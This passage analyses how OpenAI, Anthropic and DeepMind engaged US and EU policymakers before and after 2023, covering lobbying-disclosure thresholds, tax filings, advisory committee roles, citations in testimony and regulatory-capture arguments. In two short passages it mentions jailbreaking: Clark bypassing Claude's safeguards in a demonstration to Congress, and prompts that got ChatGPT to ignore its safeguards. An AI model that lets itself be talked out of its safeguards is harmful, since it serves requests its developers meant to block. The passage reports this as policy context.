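Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company must register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than a set amount on lobbying. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act*, which gives the definitions as they stood in April 2019, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid for work that includes more than one "lobbying contact" and who spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that employer on lobbying over three months. For a full-time employee, that is about 13 working days.

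A lobbying contact is a spoken or written message to certain officials about a law, a regulation or any other federal programme or policy. The officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees in the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered. Senior career managers generally are not covered either, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A lab's staff could therefore probably have discussed the AI risk framework with NIST's scientists every week without making a lobbying contact.

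At the end of 2022, a company with its own lobbyists could spend up to $14,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside lobbying firm could earn up to $3,000 a quarter from a client, without registering. The limits have since risen to $16,000 and $3,500, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

A small policy team could stay below the company limit. An employee who cost a lab $200,000 a year and spent a fifth of their time on lobbying would add $10,000 a quarter to its lobbying costs, so the lab would not have to register if it had no other lobbying costs. Two such employees would take it over the limit.

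Once a company meets the tests, it has 45 days to register. In an example from the US House's guidance, an employee contacts her local congressman in June and spends a quarter of her time on the issue, but her company does not have to register until she contacts him again in August. House and Senate officials review the filings, but only the US Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the law.

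### Which of the labs' work was exempt

The Act does not count 19 kinds of communication as lobbying contacts, and several of them match what the labs did before 2023. One is testimony to a congressional committee, including anything a witness submits for the hearing record, which covers every appearance by Brockman and Clark. The Act also exempts replies to official requests for public views and written comments in public proceedings, so OpenAI's copyright comment, the labs' written advice to NIST and Anthropic's response on the NAIRR would all be exempt. So would Clark's statements as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee and anything a lab published.

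These exceptions hide very little, because Congress publishes testimony and agencies usually post the comments they receive. For example, the public could read OpenAI's full 13-page comment on copyright.

The exception for written answers to an official's request for "specific information" matters more, because nobody has to publish the answers. If a senator's aide had emailed OpenAI in 2020 to ask what GPT-3 could do, OpenAI could have sent a long reply without counting it as a lobbying contact. The exception is sensible, since a legislator should be able to get a technical question answered without turning the engineer into a lobbyist. But the company chooses which facts to include, and a rival or critic who would have chosen others never sees the reply. Outsiders can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get it from Congress, because the Act doesn't apply there.

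The exception does not cover conversations. If the aide had phoned and Clark had only explained how language models work, the call might still not have counted as a lobbying contact, because it would not have been about a law or policy. It would have counted if he had also recommended more money for NIST, as he did at hearings.

In 2019 Clark estimated that he spent about half his time talking to people and briefing policymakers, which is well above 20 per cent. But some of those people were not officials, some of the officials worked for other governments, and some of the conversations may have involved no request. However, under the U.S. House of Representatives' guidance, exempt work can count towards the 20 per cent if it supports lobbying contacts. The days Clark spent writing testimony could therefore have counted if he also used the material to persuade congressional staff in private.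 His estimate alone doesn't show whether OpenAI should have registered him, and there is no evidence here that any of the labs broke the law.

### Zeros on a tax return

American charities must also report lobbying to the tax authorities. OpenAI's non-profit entered zero for lobbying in each year from 2019 to 2022 on its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022. It entered zero again for 2023 on the IRS's *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities* form.

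The same pages contain much larger numbers, which a reader could mistake for spending. For 2022 the return lists $204,415, which is the amount the non-profit could have spent on lobbying without paying tax on it. This limit depends on how much the organisation spends on its charitable purposes. OpenAI's non-profit spent $1,294,149 on them that year, and the formula allows $175,000 plus a tenth of everything above $1 million.

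The zeros on the return are weak evidence about the policy team, because after March 2019 most of OpenAI's staff worked for its profit-making arm, which the return does not cover. With a budget of $1.3 million, the non-profit was clearly not paying for the work of a company that was training GPT-3 and its successors.

### The first registrations

OpenAI's first registered lobbyists started work in October 2023. The law firm DLA Piper began lobbying for it on 2 October, according to *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023), an anonymous blog's copy of what appears to be a Politico newsletter. That month OpenAI also hired Chan Park, formerly Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs, as its only in-house lobbyist. A second firm, Akin Gump, joined on 21 November. According to Bloomberg Law, its team included Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, who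 was then working on AI legislation.

*OpenAI registers to lobby* reports that DLA Piper helped Altman prepare for a Senate hearing that spring, before the firm registered. The newsletter is a poor source, but it refers to earlier reporting by a named journalist, and the arrangement would not have been unusual. Testimony is exempt, so a firm can coach a witness without registering as long as the work doesn't support lobbying contacts. The public could watch Altman testify but had no official notice of who had helped him prepare.

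Anthropic registered its own lobbyist five months after OpenAI did. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2024), dated 19 March, names Rachel Appleton. The form requires lobbyists to disclose previous government posts. Appleton had worked for a congressman, the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Justice Department, and had been chief policy officer of the Drug Enforcement Administration.

The registration form shows whom Anthropic had hired but reveals much less about what it wanted. The entry under "specific lobbying issues" is just "Artificial intelligence policy", so a reader could not tell whether the lobbyist would ask for stricter rules, weaker rules or more money for NIST. Clark's public testimony of 2022 is a far better guide to Anthropic's aims, even though only the registration counts as lobbying disclosure.

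### What the labs spend now

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much more on federal lobbying in 2026 than before. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter.

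Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same period, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google has many other interests in Washington, from advertising to cloud computing, so its total doesn't show how much of the spending concerned DeepMind.

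OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. These latest figures come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

Spending figures show the scale of a company's lobbying but little about what it is asking for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". According to the same article, the companies' positions vary and some favour more oversight. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, describes OpenAI's lobbying of Congress as an attempt to stymie regulation, but spending totals can't confirm that.

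The figures are also a bad guide to the years before 2023. In the lobbying register, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had spent anything on staff lobbyists by the end of 2022, but both had already testified to Congress, and Clark had been explaining AI to policymakers for years. Axios's statement that the companies "hardly spent time in Washington just years ago" fits the register but overlooks this earlier contact. In 2023 the labs began to do more in Washington, and to do it in ways that the law counts as lobbying.

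### One contact in Brussels

OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission in 2022 show that contact with governments can stay hidden when nobody publishes the documents. Three employees met Commission officials in June to discuss the AI Act, and in September OpenAI sent its white paper to the Commission and the Council. Perrigo reported both on 20 June 2023, after freedom of information requests to the Commission. He wrote that nobody had previously reported OpenAI's lobbying in Europe.

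OpenAI's proposed wording became public only after the Council and Parliament had both adopted their positions on the AI Act. Anyone who disagreed with the wording could not respond before then, but could still try to influence the negotiations that produced the final law.

The delay also affected how people judged OpenAI's public statements. On 16 May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. He then toured world capitals and repeatedly called for global regulation. His audiences did not know that OpenAI had privately objected to parts of the EU's law. The two positions were compatible, since a company can want licences for the strongest future models and still think that GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. But if listeners had known about the objections, they could have asked Altman how he reconciled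 the two.

Perrigo's evidence is good, but some of it is stronger than the rest. TIME published the white paper in full, so readers can check every quotation from it, and OpenAI confirmed that it had sent comments that September. Perrigo's account of the June meeting relies on the Commission's note, which is an official's short summary, not a transcript. He relies on one anonymous official for what the OpenAI employees left unsaid. His article does not name the three employees or the officials they met. He also writes that OpenAI argued its case "repeatedly" in 2022, but describes only one meeting and one document.

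If the same events had happened in Washington, the public might have learned even less. One meeting would not have made any of the three employees a lobbyist. OpenAI has said that policymakers asked for its views, so it could have argued that the white paper was exempt as a written answer to a request for "specific information", although proposed amendments go well beyond that. Even if OpenAI had registered, the form would have shown only a few names and a subject, without the white paper's seven pages of argument.

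Other papers also became public late. Schyns obtained Google's July 2022 paper to the Commission, and used MEPs' own records to count their meetings with companies. A list of meetings shows who had access, but finding out how they used it takes the documents, which someone has to know enough to request.

In Britain, the public knew about the parliamentary visits to DeepMind and about Hassabis's advisory role, but could see little of what anyone said.

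### Whether briefings should be private

There is a serious case for letting labs talk to officials in private. An official who barely understands language models can ask basic questions without embarrassment. A lab can describe unreleased work, or explain how to get round a model's safeguards, without informing its rivals or potential attackers. Clark bypassed Claude's safeguards in a demonstration to members of Congress, and most companies would avoid being that frank in front of reporters. If every conversation were public, companies might send lawyers with prepared statements, and officials would learn less.

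But people don't always speak frankly in private. According to the anonymous official, OpenAI's staff gave general assurances at the June 2022 meeting but made no proposals, and they could have given the same assurances in public.

Private claims are also hard for outsiders to correct. At another meeting with the Commission, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI told officials that it could adjust an AI's instructions so that it would refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. This was true but incomplete because, as Perrigo pointed out, researchers had shown that users could sometimes get ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards with carefully worded prompts, a technique called jailbreaking. The officials may have known that already. If they didn't, no independent researcher was in the room to tell them, and nobody outside knew about the claim until the Commission released its note.

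The case for privacy is much stronger for a discussion of a model's weaknesses than for a proposed change to a law. OpenAI's white paper described safety practices in general terms and suggested new legal wording, and OpenAI did not claim in its statement to Perrigo that publishing the paper would cause harm. The Commission could have kept its conversations with OpenAI confidential and still posted the paper when it arrived. Critics would then have had three months before the Council's decision to point out, for instance, that OpenAI's wording on hiring might let an employer's CV filter escape the high-risk rules.

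## Were the labs' policy staff acting as researchers or as company representatives?

They were usually both, because the labs had combined the two jobs from the start. In 2018, Brockman told the House that OpenAI's policy arm was responsible for studying the social challenges of advanced AI and for informing policymakers. He added that OpenAI was trying to "nurture the field of AI policy", so that companies, research labs and governments would all have people who understood the subject. If that worked, OpenAI's staff would often advise officials they already knew as fellow researchers.

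A member of a lab's policy staff can do honest research and still have a reason to stress the findings that help their employer. Officials may also trust a researcher more than a company representative, so it matters which one they think they are hearing from. It could be hard to tell which role Jack Clark was speaking in.

### Three titles at one hearing

The first page of Clark's written testimony to the Senate in September 2022 listed him as a co-founder of Anthropic, co-chair of the AI Index and a member of the National AI Advisory Committee. Only the first title showed that he had a commercial interest in AI.

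Congress had created the committee in the same 2021 law that gave NIST a larger role in AI. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, it advises the President on matters such as American competitiveness, jobs, and whether the government is dealing adequately with AI's safety and ethical problems. The Secretary of Commerce appoints members to three-year terms. They are unpaid but can claim travel expenses.

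The department appointed the first 27 members on 14 April 2022, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Twelve worked for companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google, whose James Manyika was vice chair. Victoria Espinel came from BSA, a software trade group that urged the EU that September to reject proposals on general-purpose AI. Industry therefore had 13 of the 27 seats. Seven other members came from universities, and seven from non-profits and a trade union federation. OpenAI and DeepMind had no seats, though DeepMind's owner, Google, did.

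The charter provides for two kinds of outside member. The department appoints some people for their own expertise, as "special government employees", and others to represent particular interests, as representatives. Federal ethics law generally keeps special government employees out of matters that would affect their own finances, with exceptions for some broad policy questions. Representatives are free to argue for their side. NIST's announcement lists each member's employer but not which kind of member they were, so a reader could not tell whether Clark served as an expert or as a representative of AI companies.

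The charter has little else on conflicts of interest. Members with a conflict do not count towards the quorum, the minimum number who must take part before the committee can act. The charter does not define a conflict or bar members who have one from joining the discussion. Outsiders could do some checking themselves, because the committee's meetings were generally open and its records were available for inspection.

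The Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) stated that registered federal lobbyists could not serve in an individual capacity. The rule was sensible, but it gave a company's policy chief a reason not to register. There is no sign that it influenced Anthropic. But the rule excluded people based on their legal status, and Clark could spend much of his working life explaining AI to officials without being a registered lobbyist.

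Another rule required members who mentioned the committee in public statements made "in their personal capacities" to add that the views were their own. Clark listed his membership in his written testimony without such a disclaimer. He may not have needed one, because he was also speaking as a founder of Anthropic, and the rule does not clearly cover statements for an employer. Still, his testimony gave senators one company's requests alongside his membership in a presidential advisory body, and one sentence would have made clear that the requests were not the committee's.

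Clark's influence inside the committee is hard to trace. NAIAC (2025), the committee's list of its work, includes a November 2023 recommendation to monitor AI's emerging risks by collecting reports of harm. Clark had suggested something similar in 2021. Another recommendation, from October 2023, was about generative AI "away from the frontier", which was not Anthropic's main concern. The committee issued both recommendations collectively.

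### Posts at the OECD and Georgetown

From February 2020 an OECD expert group developed a method for classifying AI systems, to help governments compare the systems' risks. The OECD (2022) credits Clark as one of the group's three co-chairs and as an author of key sections of the text. More than 60 experts took part, including several European Commission officials, Elham Tabassi of NIST and Lord Clement-Jones, who had led the House of Lords inquiry. An OECD committee approved the text in January 2022.

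This was a good position from which to shape how officials thought about AI. Two of the framework's four worked examples were GPT-3, from Clark's former employer, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program. The framework was mainly meant to describe an AI system as used in a particular setting. OpenAI relied on much the same idea later in 2022, when it told the EU that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. But Clark had left OpenAI by then, and the Commission had already said in February 2020, the month the group started meeting, that it would judge AI by its use. The OECD group was probably following a view that was common among officials and also suited the labs.

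Clark co-chaired a second OECD group, on computing power, with Keith Strier of Nvidia and a British government official, Jennifer Tyldesley. The OECD's staff consulted the group when they wrote *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, a guide for governments working out how much computing power they needed for AI. An OECD committee approved it on 23 December 2022, three months after Clark had asked the Senate for a public computer. Nvidia makes the chips that such computers use, so Strier's employer had a more obvious interest in the guide than Clark's did. Strier also sat with Clark on the American advisory committee.

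Jack Clark was also an expert member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, and wrote a newsletter with more than 25,000 readers, according to *Jack Clark*, a speaker profile from the Washington think tank ITIF. CSET's *Jack Clark* adds his Georgetown fellowship and presents his June 2019 House testimony as the work of a CSET fellow, although OpenAI was paying him at the time.

His stated affiliation sometimes left out his company altogether. The programme for an OECD session in February 2021 listed him as "Policy Director" of the AI Index. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of that year but did not announce itself until May. The omission may have been innocent, since he did work on the AI Index and a new company may keep quiet while it raises money. Even so, officials at that session could not have taken Anthropic's interests into account unless he told them about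 the company.

### Moves between governments and labs

Before 2023, people mostly moved from government to the labs' policy teams rather than the reverse. Verity Harding, who joined DeepMind in 2016, Anna Makanju, who became OpenAI's head of public policy in 2021, and Michael Sellitto, who was at Anthropic by December 2023, had all worked for governments first. Hiring a former official gives a lab knowledge of how governments make decisions and, usually, government contacts.

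Some former lab employees went into government once there were institutes to test AI. Jade Leung left a policy research job at OpenAI for the British taskforce in 2023. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Governments could hardly have staffed these institutes without people who had worked on large models, and most of those people had worked for a lab.

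The AI Index's 2021 report had 13 authors. By the end of 2023, three of them (Clark, Sellitto and Deep Ganguli) were at Anthropic, and a fourth, Manyika, was at Google. These affiliations do not make the figures wrong, and the other authors included well-known academics. But when Clark described the AI Index to Congress as a source of independent data, he was describing a project in which people from his own company had a large part.

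The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports criticism of people with links to technology interests who enter government and pursue policies those interests want. Its example is Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser who helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic asked the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the restrictions. But Buchanan had not come from Anthropic, and both may have favoured the restrictions because they thought them right. The example is evidence that people who knew one another shared views, which is weaker than evidence that a company had placed someone in office.

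### How research became testimony

The labs' witnesses drew heavily on their own research. Brockman's 2018 testimony had eight footnotes, six of which cited sources that OpenAI had written or co-written. Clark's 2022 testimony footnoted 27 sources, seven of which came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Clark himself. This was partly unavoidable, because few other people were measuring large AI systems. But a committee checking a claim would often have found that the witness or a colleague had produced the evidence.

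One example is Clark's figure for China's share of the leading papers on re-identification, which he credited to "recent research". That research was *Measuring AI Development*, a December 2021 CSET report. CSET's *Tag Archive* lists Clark as its first author, with Kyle Miller and Rebecca Gelles. His footnote gave the report's title, link and year but not its authors. In CSET's *Introduction* to the report, he and his co-authors also propose that the US government monitor AI continuously, which was one of his requests to the Senate.

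The figure came from a published method that other researchers could test, so there is no reason to distrust it. Clark was also more open about his employer than some academics have been. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a well-known 2024 article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company ties. Clark's testimony had Anthropic's name at the top, and he left out only that he was citing his own work.

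The AI Index figures on China raise a similar problem. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI*, an interview with Clark and two colleagues, Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI warned that people who want more public funding may choose numbers that suggest underinvestment. Clark later used AI Index numbers to ask the Senate for funding. He also included some that favoured America, such as its lead in conference citations, so he did not pick only the most alarming ones.

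Clark's argument for public measurement had also first appeared in a research paper. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments learned about AI mainly by calling groups of experts together, which was too slow and haphazard. They wanted officials to measure AI systems already in use and to track research continuously. For example, a government could keep testing face-recognition products for bias, or estimate from published papers which organisations were using the most computing power. It could start with pilot projects, such as a register of harm caused by AI.

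Clark repeated much of this in his Senate testimony a year later. He again called for "measurement and monitoring", recounted how NIST had expanded its face-recognition tests after *Gender Shades*, and warned about surveillance research. He then made the same case in an academic book, *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark 2023).

Clark's Senate testimony covered the public money but left out two points from his 2021 paper with Whittlestone. In the paper, they had put checking whether AI systems obeyed regulation first among the uses of their scheme. They also feared that, without active government involvement, industry would capture the standards for such checks and "mark their own work". Clark may simply have fitted the argument to his audience, since America had no general AI law to enforce, whereas the EU had proposed one four months before the paper came out.

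The paper set a limit that was convenient for the labs. According to a footnote, governments would look at what was on sale and would not seek "privileged access" to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could get. Anthropic had nothing on sale in 2021 or 2022, so officials could not have used this scheme to test its models. The limit may have made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it excluded unreleased models, which officials knew least about. Whittlestone and Clark did allow for companies to share confidential information about security threats. They thanked Anthropic's Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Alexandra Belias, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts.

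### Honest brokers

In January 2024, Clark told Axios that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" who generated information and passed it on. He hoped this would show lawmakers why the government needed its own understanding of AI. On this account, a lab's staff find things out and tell officials, who decide what to do.

Some of the labs' advice was what one would expect from researchers. OpenAI admitted to Congress in 2019 that it did not know how to gather systematic evidence of GPT-2's dangers. DeepMind told NIST that filters for toxic text could make a model worse for marginalised groups. Neither statement helped the labs sell anything, and officials would have struggled to learn either from a company's marketing.

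*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) defines "honest broker" more strictly, as someone who widens a policymaker's choices by presenting varied evidence. An issue advocate narrows those choices by arguing for a particular policy. By that definition, Clark was an issue advocate for public measurement. At the House hearing of 26 June 2019, Meredith Whittaker, not Clark, proposed compulsory assessments and company liability.

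Clark was an advocate, but he generally reported facts accurately. His requests in the same Axios interview served both public and commercial interests. He asked for money for NIST and the public research computer, and for clearer copyright rules on training AI, which Anthropic needed as much as OpenAI did.

### Knowledge the state lacked

Another defence of the labs is that governments had nobody else to ask. Clark told Axios that he was "made uneasy" by how much more his company knew about AI than lawmakers did. In 2016, British ministers could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy, and few officials anywhere could try GPT-3 when it came out. If the labs had stayed away to avoid being suspected of lobbying, officials would have written rules for systems they had never seen.

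The labs were a better source than outsiders on what happened inside them, such as how people misused GPT-3 or what a new model cost to train. This was much less true of products already on sale. On bias in face-recognition software, for example, an independent researcher such as Joy Buolamwini was a better source than the industry.

Governments can also require companies to share what they know rather than rely on their goodwill. *The Closing Window* (2026) says governments still lack this knowledge and warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. A lab would then have to report these facts whether or not they supported its policy positions, whereas in a voluntary briefing it can choose what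 to share.

The labs' staff did try to reduce officials' dependence on company briefings. Clark told the House in 2019 that industry data had its own biases, and for years he asked governments to hire people who could measure AI themselves. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments failed to do this, companies would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. They would probably not have written that if they had wanted officials to stay dependent.

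### Regulatory capture

On the most critical reading, the labs were engaged in regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the firms those rules should govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is especially prone to it. An industry has more money than the general public and more at stake in each rule. AI technology also changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Capture doesn't require bribery or other corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees, but also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

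In a 2022 white paper, OpenAI asked the EU to narrow the AI Act in ways that suited OpenAI. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on connecting law and language technology, gives the white paper as an example of capture, which it defines as a regulator advancing an industry's interests over the public's. But the white paper shows only what OpenAI wanted. Showing capture would also require evidence that lawmakers agreed because of OpenAI and that the public was worse off. The evidence that OpenAI changed the law is weak, and the final Act gave it duties it had not asked for.

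Capture can also work through ideas, if officials come to see a subject as the industry does. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for this in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It codes what people said to find the understandings of AI they shared, including industry's versions of the public interest. This method can identify which ideas dominated a hearing but is less suited to showing who introduced them.

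OpenAI's figure of a 300,000-fold rise in computing power is a small example of a lab's influence in the earlier period. By 2019, when Don Beyer cited it to Clark, the figure had become part of how at least one legislator thought about AI. It was roughly right for the projects OpenAI had chosen, so nobody had misled Beyer about the basic trend.

Tran and colleagues tested the more specific fear that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After dropping short comments, mass campaigns and attached material, they had 2,664. They used language models and hand checks to extract the sources that each comment cited.

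Businesses included fewer citations than most other organisations. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, and 38 commenters, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 per cent of it. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators.

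This is useful evidence against a crude version of the charge, but it reveals little about the three labs. The business group's 709 comments came from all kinds of firms, and OpenAI's copyright comment, with 72 footnotes, was nothing like the typical one. Tran and colleagues also counted citations without measuring how much officials relied on them, and they did not study private meetings or testimony, where the labs did much of their work. They point out that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

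### Who would have paid?

A simple test of these readings is to ask who each request would have burdened. If the labs were mainly public-spirited experts, some of their requests should have placed a heavy burden on the labs themselves. If they were trying to shape the rules in their own favor, the burden should have fallen on rivals or the public.

| Request | Who would mainly have paid | Cost to the lab |
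|---|---|---|
| More public money for AI research (OpenAI, 2016–19) | Taxpayers | None, and more trained people to hire |
| Government measurement and testing (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2018–22) | Taxpayers | Possible bad results for its own products |
| A public computer for academics (Anthropic, 2022) | Taxpayers | A smaller advantage in hiring |
| Free use of copyrighted work for training (OpenAI, 2019–20) | Writers, musicians and other rights holders | None |
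| No automatic high-risk status (OpenAI, 2022) | Customers, and people harmed by faults the maker could have fixed | None |
| Exemption for providers that study and limit misuse (OpenAI, 2022) | Rivals with weaker controls | Little, since OpenAI said it already did this |
| Faster addition of uses to the high-risk list (OpenAI, 2022) | Companies serving those uses, including OpenAI | Possible new duties |
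| More attention to long-term risks (DeepMind, 2021) | Developers that chose to follow the advice | Small |
| Researchers' access to AI systems without company control (Anthropic, 2022) | AI companies, including Anthropic | Less control over who tested its models |

Taxpayers would have paid for most of what the labs asked of Congress, as is normal for research, and the public would have shared the benefits. Few of the requests would have hurt rivals, which supports the claim that technology companies seldom lobby for barriers to competition. OpenAI's proposed exemption came closest to such a barrier, because companies that let people download their models would have found it harder to qualify.

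The usual argument about labs and their rivals leaves out writers and customers, yet two of OpenAI's most important requests would have harmed them. They were also poorly placed to object. A novelist in 2019 probably did not know that the patent office was asking about AI training, and a small firm building on GPT-3 in 2022 could not see what OpenAI had sent to Brussels.

Clark's call for public testing is harder to classify. Testing would have exposed a lab's faults to buyers and journalists, and he asked for it while founding a company that would one day sell AI. But Anthropic also wanted more tests for its own use, so the government would have been paying for some of its product development. The idea was good, but it demanded little of Anthropic at the time, and testing is much less of a burden than a law with penalties. Whittlestone and Clark presented measurement partly as a way to intervene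 with "a lighter touch than regulation".

OpenAI's objection to high-risk status served its own interests, but it had some merit, because customers such as the recruitment agency were better placed to carry out some of the duties. Exempting OpenAI from the duties that only it could carry out would have protected it at the expense of its customers and the people they assessed. Sorting the request by cost cannot separate the reasonable part from the self-serving part.

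The test also cannot show anyone's motives, since a person may sincerely believe in a policy that makes their employer richer. It can make a promise that is easy to keep look generous. Clark's answer to Senator Klobuchar about researchers' access is an example, since her bill was aimed at social media platforms and Anthropic was unlikely to have to comply soon. The test also leaves out whatever the labs asked for in private and everything they chose not to ask for. None of the pre-2023 requests in the table was for compulsory reporting, licences or liability for AI developers, the measures that would have burdened the labs most.

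Lab leaders have since asked for some binding rules, and critics have called that capture too. In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks and accept outside testing. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would have to pay for the assessments and tests, but smaller competitors covered by the law might find the same costs harder to bear.
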